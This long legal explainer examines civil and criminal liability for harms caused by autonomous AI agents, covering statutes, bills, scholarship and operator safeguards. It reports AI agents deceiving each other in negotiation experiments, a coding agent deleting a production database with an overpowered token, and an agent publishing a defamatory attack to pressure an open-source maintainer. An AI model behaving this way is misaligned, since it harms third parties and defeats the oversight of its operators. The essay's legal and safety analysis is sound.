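California's Assembly Bill 316 applies to civil claims against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

This excuse is about causation. If someone carelessly leaves a valve unlocked and a vandal opens it, the vandal's decision can sometimes break the legal link between that carelessness and the flood. A company might have argued that its automated agent's decision broke the link in the same way, but California no longer allows that argument.

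Defendants can still raise other defences, because the statute expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The dental practice could show that it took reasonable care, that a reasonable operator would not have foreseen the break-in, and that the supplier of the rival's booking system was partly to blame for the flaw. Although lawyers cannot argue that the agent did it by itself, they can easily rephrase this as an argument that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do.

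Like Utah's similar rule, the statute does not change the required mental state. Because the claimant has to prove knowledge, a defendant who says that nobody knew a statement was false is not raising a defence. The statute therefore creates no new liability for a careful operator.

### Requiring intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, known as TRAIGA, took effect on the same day as AB 316. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Its discrimination rule requires an intent to discriminate, and worse results for a protected group do not by themselves prove that intent. For some other prohibitions, the unlawful purpose must be the "sole intent". Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem.

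TRAIGA therefore does not apply to the dental practice, and it would not apply to many careless companies either. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself because its developer skimped on testing, nobody intended that result, so the teenager's family would have to rely on negligence or product liability, which the Act leaves in place.

The Act gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through complaints or its own testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This addresses the worry that operators who look for problems create evidence against themselves. Legislators who lower the required state of mind would have even more reason to include such a defence, because knowing about a risk would then be more likely to make a defendant liable.

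The federal Take It Down Act also keeps a demanding mental element. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) described it in August as the main AI-specific federal law so far. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. If an agent created and posted such an image unprompted, its operator would probably not have committed the offence. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid report, regardless of what the poster knew.

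### Reckless operators and careless developers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers only intentional access, so it is poorly suited to the intrusions of 2026. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

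Reports differ on the state of mind the bill would require of operators. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley planned to make users liable for "reckless deployment". A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes an operator who knows that its agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking.

A rule about reckless deployment would let prosecutors examine OpenAI's decision to restart its tests in July without proving that anyone wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. The bill would add much less to existing law if prosecutors had to prove that the operator knew its agent would cause hacking damage. Roll Call's version also makes more sense, because software cannot be reckless.

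葉 reports a lower threshold for developers, who would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The leading developers test their models' hacking skills, so they could rarely dispute the first condition, and most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

"Should have known" describes negligence, so a developer could be convicted at a lower level of fault than an operator. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Prison would be hard to justify for ordinary carelessness, which does not meet even the *Model Penal Code*'s standard for negligence. The same test would be much easier to defend as a basis for awarding damages.

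The dental practice should avoid liability under either version of the operator rule, because it tested the agent and did not knowingly run a serious risk of hacking. If the developer had also installed reasonable safeguards, the rival would recover nothing under the bill.

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Existing hacking law does not make creators liable in that way.

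The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would add a standard close to negligence to federal law. It would impose a duty of care on developers and operators to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A careful operator would normally satisfy that duty.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write technical standards for deploying AI agents, covering tamper-proof logs and a continuous inventory of every agent an organisation runs, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations.

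The bill could affect what a court thinks an operator should have known, although neither sponsor presents it as changing who is liable. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the sponsors are concerned that employees and outside vendors can introduce agents without an organisation's knowledge. Once a published standard recommends an inventory of agents, an organisation without one will find it harder to excuse not knowing about them.

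### Liability without fault

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. A claimant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about the product. The claimant could also sue without proving fault if the product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when used in a foreseeable way.

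The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so the rival clinic's $8,000 loss would count. American negligence law often excludes such losses, and the EU's new product liability directive does not cover them. Whether the clinic could sue is less clear. The bill refers to harm to a "business", but its list of who may bring a claim includes only attorneys general, individuals and their representatives, and classes of individuals. A dentist who owned the clinic personally would have a better chance than a company.

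Under the bill, a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so the developer could not argue that hacking was never part of the design. But a claimant alleging careless design would still have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a *foreseeable* risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The strict liability provision has no such requirement, but the bill does not define "defective condition". If judges applied the usual test for a design defect, a developer could again argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

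The bill would hold an operator, which it calls a deployer, liable as a developer only if the operator substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it. Operators would usually avoid this liability, because using the product as the developer intended is neither modification nor misuse.

Under one harsh exception, the operator can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise beyond reach. Suppose the dental practice had built its agent on a free model from a company that later went bankrupt. The practice could have to pay for a defect it neither created nor knew about, and its right to reimbursement from the developer would be worth little. The exception gives the victim someone to sue and encourages operators to choose solvent suppliers, but a dentist is poorly placed to judge a software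 company's finances.

The bill would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. A developer could therefore be liable without fault for harm that occurred when the law still required fault.

Congress also cannot remove every mental element by statute. *Sullivan* and *Gertz* rest on the First Amendment, so a federal claim for reputational injury could not make a developer strictly liable for false statements that those cases protect. The bill's finding that its framework works "without implicating expressive speech" would not bind a court.

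Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft released in October 2026, goes furthest in removing the fault requirement. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that third parties could sue developers more easily. The rival clinic is a third party because it never bought the agent or agreed to its terms. On these accounts, the draft would give the clinic a claim against the developer but not against the practice. The developer could reasonably object that it does not control the access each operator gives an agent.

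The law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, Roll Call reported. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposes strict liability only for catastrophic harm. Its model bill covers the few companies that train or control the most advanced AI models, and excludes operators and users. It would bar the defence that a model "acted on its own".

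The Future of Life Institute bases its proposal on the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for damage to the neighbours' houses even if he was careful, because care cannot remove the danger. The comparison is persuasive for a model that might help cause a mass disaster, but much less so for an agent that books dental appointments. The rival clinic could not use this rule to recover for 40 cancelled appointments, because the harm is not catastrophic.

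### What the agent's behaviour can prove

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs create risks but have no intentions. They would therefore apply objective standards to the people and companies that design, deploy and use these programs. A court could presume that those people and companies intended the foreseeable consequences of their actions, require them to take reasonable care, or hold them strictly liable.

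Ayres and Balkin point out that the actual malice rule in defamation law exists so that people are not afraid to speak, and a program cannot be afraid. They would treat a false output more like a defective product. But a developer that fears defect claims might make its model refuse every question about politicians, and users would lose accurate answers along with false ones.

A standard of reasonable care would not make the dental practice liable. But Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should be able to lower the standard of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. That principle could be extended to judge the agent's act as if a receptionist had done it, which would restore the protection the rival loses when software replaces an employee. This rule would also be narrower than liability for all harm, because the practice would pay only if the act would have been wrongful for a person.

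Gervais and Nay would let a court treat an agent's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular legal rule. They propose weighing five factors:

- **Autonomy and initiative:** whether the agent chose its own means without human control.
- **Goal persistence:** whether it kept adapting in order to reach an objective.
- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its design led people to trust it.
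- **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
- **Deployment context:** whether it was working in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people.

They also ran two experiments to test whether AI agents behave in ways that would lead courts to infer a person's intent. In the first, an agent had to build a web server that checked users' logins. Over 50 trials, it encountered missing software, file permission errors, network conflicts and corrupted settings, in random order and with varying severity.

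The agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it almost never just repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of obstacle were present than in the mildest trials. Gervais and Nay think it did better because small fixes had become impossible, so it started again with a new approach, such as another programming language.

In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions. One wanted low costs, flexibility and access to the source code, while the other wanted high revenue and protection for its intellectual property. They had no contract templates or negotiating scripts. Every session ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents invented contract terms that were not in their instructions and deceived each other, for example by making up budget ceilings.

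Gervais and Nay acknowledge that the settings were controlled, that they tested only selected kinds of behaviour, and that the results do not establish consciousness or moral agency. The numbers also leave some room for doubt, because an agent that changed its goal in 6 per cent of trials on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of never doing so in 50 trials. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human direction. The article presents this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a reason for people to check the scoring.

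The hardest part of the dental case is the dispute about means, since nobody doubts that the practice wanted full appointment books. The first experiment does not resolve that dispute, because it suggests only that an agent will stick to the goal it has been given. The second is more relevant because the agents deceived each other without being told to. A company that reads those results and then lets a similar agent negotiate has reason to expect false statements. If the company has never heard of the experiment, the results are better evidence of negligence than of recklessness.

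The five factors are also poor at separating careful operators from careless ones, because none of them directly measures the operator's precautions. Most AI agents are autonomous, persistent and hard to explain, so three of the factors would usually point towards intent. In a tort case, the practice could therefore be treated as having meant to cancel the appointments, a harsher description than strict liability requires.

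Gervais and Nay are more cautious about criminal law. They would not attribute a guilty mind to the agent, and would focus instead on people who recklessly deploy dangerous systems. They also suggest new endangerment offences for knowingly exposing others to an unjustifiable danger, even if no harm results. The dental practice would not be guilty of reckless deployment or endangerment.

Gervais and Nay's discussion of animals suggests a middle course. Courts do not have to decide what a dog intended. An owner who knows that a dog is abnormally dangerous can be strictly liable for the harm it does, as can anyone who keeps a wild animal. If a similar rule applied to AI agents, the practice would be liable for a second break-in if it kept using the agent after learning of the first. It would be liable for the first only if courts treated every agent as a wild animal. Gervais and Nay prefer to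 attribute an agent's conduct to the people behind it because an agent, unlike a dog, has designers who chose its objectives.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang use an agent's behaviour only as evidence about people. They treat the goals the agent pursues as evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. In the dental case, the restrictions and weekly checks would count in the practice's favour as evidence of care. The agent's pursuit of full appointment books would show that the practice wanted them full, but not that it wanted a break-in.

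This approach shares a weakness with systems intentionality: a trained model's rare act may be no evidence of anyone's aims. It is still the safest of the three for a criminal trial, as long as the court does not treat the agent's determination as proof of the operator's determination.

### Should the careful operator pay?

There is a good argument for making the dental practice compensate the rival clinic even though the practice did nothing wrong, because it chose to use the agent and keeps the savings. The clinic did nothing wrong either, and one of them will bear the $8,000 loss unless the developer pays. The practice's lack of fault is a far stronger objection to a criminal conviction than to an order to pay damages.

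Another objection is that strict liability would discourage useful agents, but the practice would stop using its agent only if the expected losses exceeded the savings. In that case, stopping would probably be right. Suppose the agent saves the practice $1,500 a month and, despite reasonable care, causes outsiders an average loss of $200 a month. Under negligence law, the practice keeps the whole saving and the outsiders bear the losses. Under strict liability, it pays the $200, is still $1,300 better off, and keeps using the agent. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence law gives people who take due care no reason to limit how much of a risky activity they engage in.

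The calculation is less reassuring if most of the benefit goes to other people, as with the diagnostic agent in a hospital, or if one rare loss could bankrupt a small firm. Gervais and Nay suggest mandatory insurance or pooled compensation funds, which would help with the bankruptcy risk. Insurance would also encourage operators to choose safer agents if those agents cost less to insure.

The difficulty of proving negligence is the strongest practical argument against relying on it. The rival may know only that 40 appointments disappeared. To prove carelessness, it would have to find out how the practice tested, restricted and monitored the agent, and an expert could easily cost more than $8,000. Strict liability would avoid most of that expense, although the rival would still have to trace the cancellations to the practice's agent.

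Gervais and Nay would allow courts to draw adverse inferences against a defendant that cannot explain its system's behaviour. That could be unfair to the dentist, since even the developer may be unable to explain why a trained model made a particular choice. It would be fairer to draw the inference from missing logs, because the dentist can record what the agent did without understanding why it did it.

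## What operators of autonomous agents can control

The hypothetical review website could face legal action from three parties: the builder it called a fraudster, the supplier whose database its agent opened, and a prosecutor. Each would have to prove something different about the firm's state of mind, and in some cases whether they could do so changes on the ninth day, when the complaint arrives.

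### The review and the database entry

In the United States, the builder, as a private figure, could recover his actual losses by proving that the firm was careless. Because a builder's honesty is likely to be a matter of public concern, he would have to prove actual malice to recover punitive damages or damages without proof of loss. He would probably fail to prove it for the first night, when nobody at the firm had read the review, but he would have a much better case if the agent repeated the accusation in a new version after he complained. This assumes that section 230 does not protect the firm's own generated text.

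An English court would not need to know what the firm believed, but the builder would have to show that the review had seriously harmed his reputation or was likely to. A German court could order the firm to stop without finding it at fault. If the review was falsely presented as a customer's, the FTC could also act.

The supplier's main difficulty in a negligence claim would be that its loss, probably the cost of investigators, is purely financial. A CFAA claim or a prosecution over the first entry would probably fail, because nobody at the firm intended it.

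For those claims, the complaint is relevant only to entries that come after it. If the owner restarts the nightly schedule without changing anything, he may fear another entry without wanting one. An English jury may find that a person intended a result he foresaw as virtually certain, but one earlier entry does not make a second virtually certain.

| Claim | State of mind on the first night | State of mind after the complaint | Settled or a guess? |
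|---|---|---|---|
| Builder, US defamation, actual losses | Carelessness | Carelessness, which is easier to prove for a new version | Standard settled; how it applies to unreviewed output is a guess |
| Builder, US defamation, punitive or presumed damages | Knowledge or serious doubt that the statement was false | The same, but the complaint may supply the doubt | Standard settled; whether a nightly rewrite is a new publication is a guess |
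| Builder, English defamation | None | None | Rule settled; applying it to an AI agent's text is a fairly safe guess |
| Builder, German order to stop | None | None | Rule settled; applying it to AI text rests on a provisional ruling |
| FTC, fake review, order to stop | None | None | Settled |
| FTC, fake review, civil penalty | Knew, or should have known, that the practice was deceptive and banned | The same | Standard settled; whether the rule covers this site is a guess |
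| Supplier, negligence | Carelessness about the agent's access | Carelessness, which is easier to prove if nothing changed | Standard settled; recovery of purely financial loss is a guess |
| Supplier, CFAA | Intent to enter without permission | The same, for any later entry | Requirement settled; whether restarting the agent shows intent is a guess |
| Prosecutor, hacking | Intent to enter and, in Britain and Australia, knowledge that the entry was unauthorised | The same, for any later entry | As for the supplier's CFAA claim, but with proof beyond reasonable doubt |

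### Rules and credentials

An operator can instruct an agent not to do something, or it can make the act impossible. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses, had relied on instructions when it lost its database on 24 April 2026. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in a test environment when it came across a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the live data at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent used an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions.

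The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping its customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Railway recovered the missing data on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion. The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, which it had broken. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, however the agent interpreted its rules.

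Crane complains that Railway did not offer limited tokens, and writes that he would never have stored this one if he had known what it could do. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, answers for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. But most of the narrower tokens he lists are limited to a project or group of projects, not to one kind of action. If a rental business sued PocketOS for negligence, this disagreement could matter a great deal, because storing an overpowered token is harder to excuse when a safer one was available. It would not affect intent, since nobody at PocketOS wanted the deletion.

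The review firm should forbid its agent to use other people's passwords, because the instruction would be good evidence that nobody intended the entry. In a negligence claim, the supplier would ask whether the firm had enforced it, for example by preventing the agent's browser from submitting login forms. Alston & Bird think that intent could become easier to prove in a criminal case if an operator knowingly granted excessive permissions or ignored earlier warnings.

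### Approval before irreversible acts

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) announced that customers would have 48 hours to undo a deletion made by a program, as they already did for one made by hand on its website. An operator that can make an act reversible in this way has much less need for a person to approve it. But some acts can't be reversed, such as reading the supplier's records or accusing a customer of fraud. The usual safeguard for these is to have the agent ask a person first.

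People are bad at reviewing an agent's requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the agent asked to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was explaining why it had made automated checks the default. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, so careful professionals might do better. But the decline over a session suggests that people approve requests out of habit, and so does the behaviour of real users, who approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes.

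Some users stop reviewing their agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. It attributes 80 of them partly to users who had approved everything in advance, and 31 partly to approval requests that displayed a command without explaining its effect.

Operators can reduce unsafe approvals by giving reviewers more information in each request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged 960 requests, half of them unsafe. In the paper's main example, a user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file that it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the file name look fine. Volunteers who saw an ordinary request approved 55 per cent of the unsafe acts. Those who also saw the user's original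 instruction and the combined effect of the agent's steps approved 24.2 per cent. A plain log of the same facts reduced the figure to 32.5 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the extra information, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

Letting users set rules in advance was less successful in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment with 113 participants who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had written standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of this overreach than those who judged every action separately. Their rules mostly told the agent to ask for approval, which they usually gave. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching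 actions that went through.

Checking finished work is also difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the automatic checks. Participants missed the fault in 43 of 71 tasks with faulty code, and in 34 of those 43 they were highly confident that the code was right. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This difference may only mean that careful people take longer, but a few seconds is probably not enough time for anyone to check a serious claim.

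The review firm should therefore ask for few approvals and allow time for each one. Spending 30 seconds on each of 1,000 reviews would take an employee more than eight hours, probably spent mostly on clicking. Spending ten minutes on each of the 20 reviews that mention a conviction would take three hours and 20 minutes and leave time to look for a court record.

An employee who approves requests without reading them can leave the firm worse off than having no reviewer. If the site advertises its reviews as checked by a person, the firm is making a false claim of review, like the lawyer's in *Clomon*, without having taken any more care. The firm's risk is greater in the database case. If the agent had asked to log in with the password it had found, and the employee had approved the request unread, the supplier would have a dated record of a person authorising the entry. Its CFAA claim currently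 lacks that evidence of intent. The employee could testify that he never read the request, but the firm's defence would then depend on a jury believing that he had been careless.

### Samples, logs and complaints

The firm can read a sample of what the agent has published, but a random sample is inefficient when serious errors are rare. If ten of 1,000 reviews contain a serious falsehood, reading 50 at random gives only about a 40 per cent chance of finding one. Sampling only the reviews that make serious allegations is more efficient. If 20 of the reviews report convictions and eight of those convictions are invented, reading ten of the 20 is almost certain to reveal the problem. Sampling mainly affects whether the firm was negligent, although ignoring a bad result would be evidence of recklessness.

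Logs affect what either side can prove. A record of the firm's instructions would support its claim that nobody intended the entry, and a record of the pages the agent opened could save the supplier an expensive investigation. Alston & Bird also recommend keeping records of permissions, approvals and security alerts, because they may establish which risks the organisation knew about. These records would help the supplier if they showed that the firm had ignored an earlier break-in.

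Having a person read complaints means somebody knows about the problem earlier, but if nobody reads them, the agent may repeat the accusation every night. Each repetition adds to the builder's losses and makes the firm look more careless.

Acting quickly is especially valuable in England. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a publisher can offer a correction, an apology and compensation (an "offer of amends") before it files a defence. If the builder accepts, his claim ends. If the two sides cannot agree on the amount of compensation, a judge sets it, usually with a discount for a prompt apology. If the builder refuses, the offer is a defence unless he proves that the firm knew, or had reason to believe, that the statement referred to him and was false and defamatory. In *Milne v Express Newspapers* (2004), the Court of Appeal interpreted "reason to believe" as requiring something like recklessness.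 The firm's state of mind therefore matters to this defence, although it did not matter to liability, and a firm that had not read the review would be in a good position to use the defence.

For the database, the firm should stop the agent before its next run and tell the supplier what it read.

If the firm later wants to drop a safeguard, such as the check on reported convictions, it should write down its reasons first, as Cohen and colleagues advise, because a record written after an accident would look like an excuse. The reasons also have to be good, since the builder's lawyer could use a weak one against the firm. Getting reviews out six hours sooner, for example, is a poor justification for publishing unchecked accusations of fraud, and a manager who has to sign a statement giving that reason may decide to keep the check.

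### Contracts with the developer

The firm may be able to recover only a small part of its losses from the developer. Business terms for AI models commonly make the customer responsible for checking the output and cap the developer's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the firm pays $200 a month and owes the builder $60,000, such a cap would let it recover at most $2,400. A larger customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap or an indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses), but an indemnity is worth little if the developer goes bankrupt.

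The builder and the supplier never agreed to these terms, so neither the firm nor the developer can use them to defeat their claims. The firm cannot defend against the builder's claim by citing the developer's promises, and in California it could not argue that the agent acted autonomously either. A contract also cannot change what anyone intended. If the firm has accepted "all responsibility" for the agent's acts, it may have to reimburse the developer, but that clause does not make the firm guilty of intentional hacking.

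Other contract terms can affect what the firm knows. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover security, logging, incident notification and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. If the developer has to warn customers when its agents start using passwords they find, the firm has a chance to block logins. Once warned, the firm can no longer argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem, so somebody there needs to read the warnings.

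### Insurance

An ordinary American business policy might have covered the builder's claim, because the standard general liability policy insures against "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and personal and advertising injury (Carrier Management, 2026). These exclusions apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase American courts often interpret broadly, so the firm would gain little by arguing that its own nightly schedule was the real cause.

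Jones Day (2026) notes that the exclusion is optional, so two firms with similar policies may have different cover. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) had seen more and more insurers apply to state regulators for permission to use it. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were also spreading through policies for professional errors. In Australia, commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* in the trade publication Insurance News.

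The entry into the database would more naturally fall under a cyber policy, but such policies developed mainly to protect companies from hackers, and here the intruder was the insured company's own agent. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers spent years defining a hack and that AI agents have raised new questions about the definition. Some companies see a business opportunity in this gap. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to monitor a customer's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

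Even without an AI exclusion, whether the insurer pays can depend on the firm's state of mind. The standard general liability policy excludes defamatory material that the insured published knowing it was false. That exclusion would not apply to the first review, because nobody had read it. If the owner investigated the complaint, learned that the builder had no conviction and let the agent publish the accusation again, the firm could lose its cover at the same time as its liability increased.

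### An operator who was hard to identify

None of this helps a victim who cannot find the operator. In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then published a long blog post attacking him by name. His account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the post as defamatory and as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

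The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so none of those companies could see everything the agent was doing.

The operator said that nobody had told the agent to attack Shambaugh and nobody had reviewed the post before it appeared. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the post drew criticism, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running. The agent ran for six days after publishing the post.

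If Shambaugh sued in the United States, those messages would be good evidence of carelessness, because the agent was reporting to a person who told it to stop. If a court treated him as a public figure, he would also need to prove actual malice. The messages would be weaker evidence of that, because an operator who had not read the post could hardly have doubted its truth. But the operator chose what to disclose, and no outsider has the full logs. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI.

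To resolve that, he would first have to identify the operator, perhaps by asking a court to order GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, to disclose who opened the account. The model companies might each hold part of the conversation, but to find it they would have to know which customer to look for.

Farrar describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. They compare systems with a clear owner to dogs, and those without one to foxes or, if dangerous, wolves. The matplotlib agent had an owner who was reading its messages and could have switched it off, but for several days it appeared to fit the fox category. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to switch it off, and the account went quiet. If the agent's profile had included a contact address that a person read, he could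 have asked on the first day.
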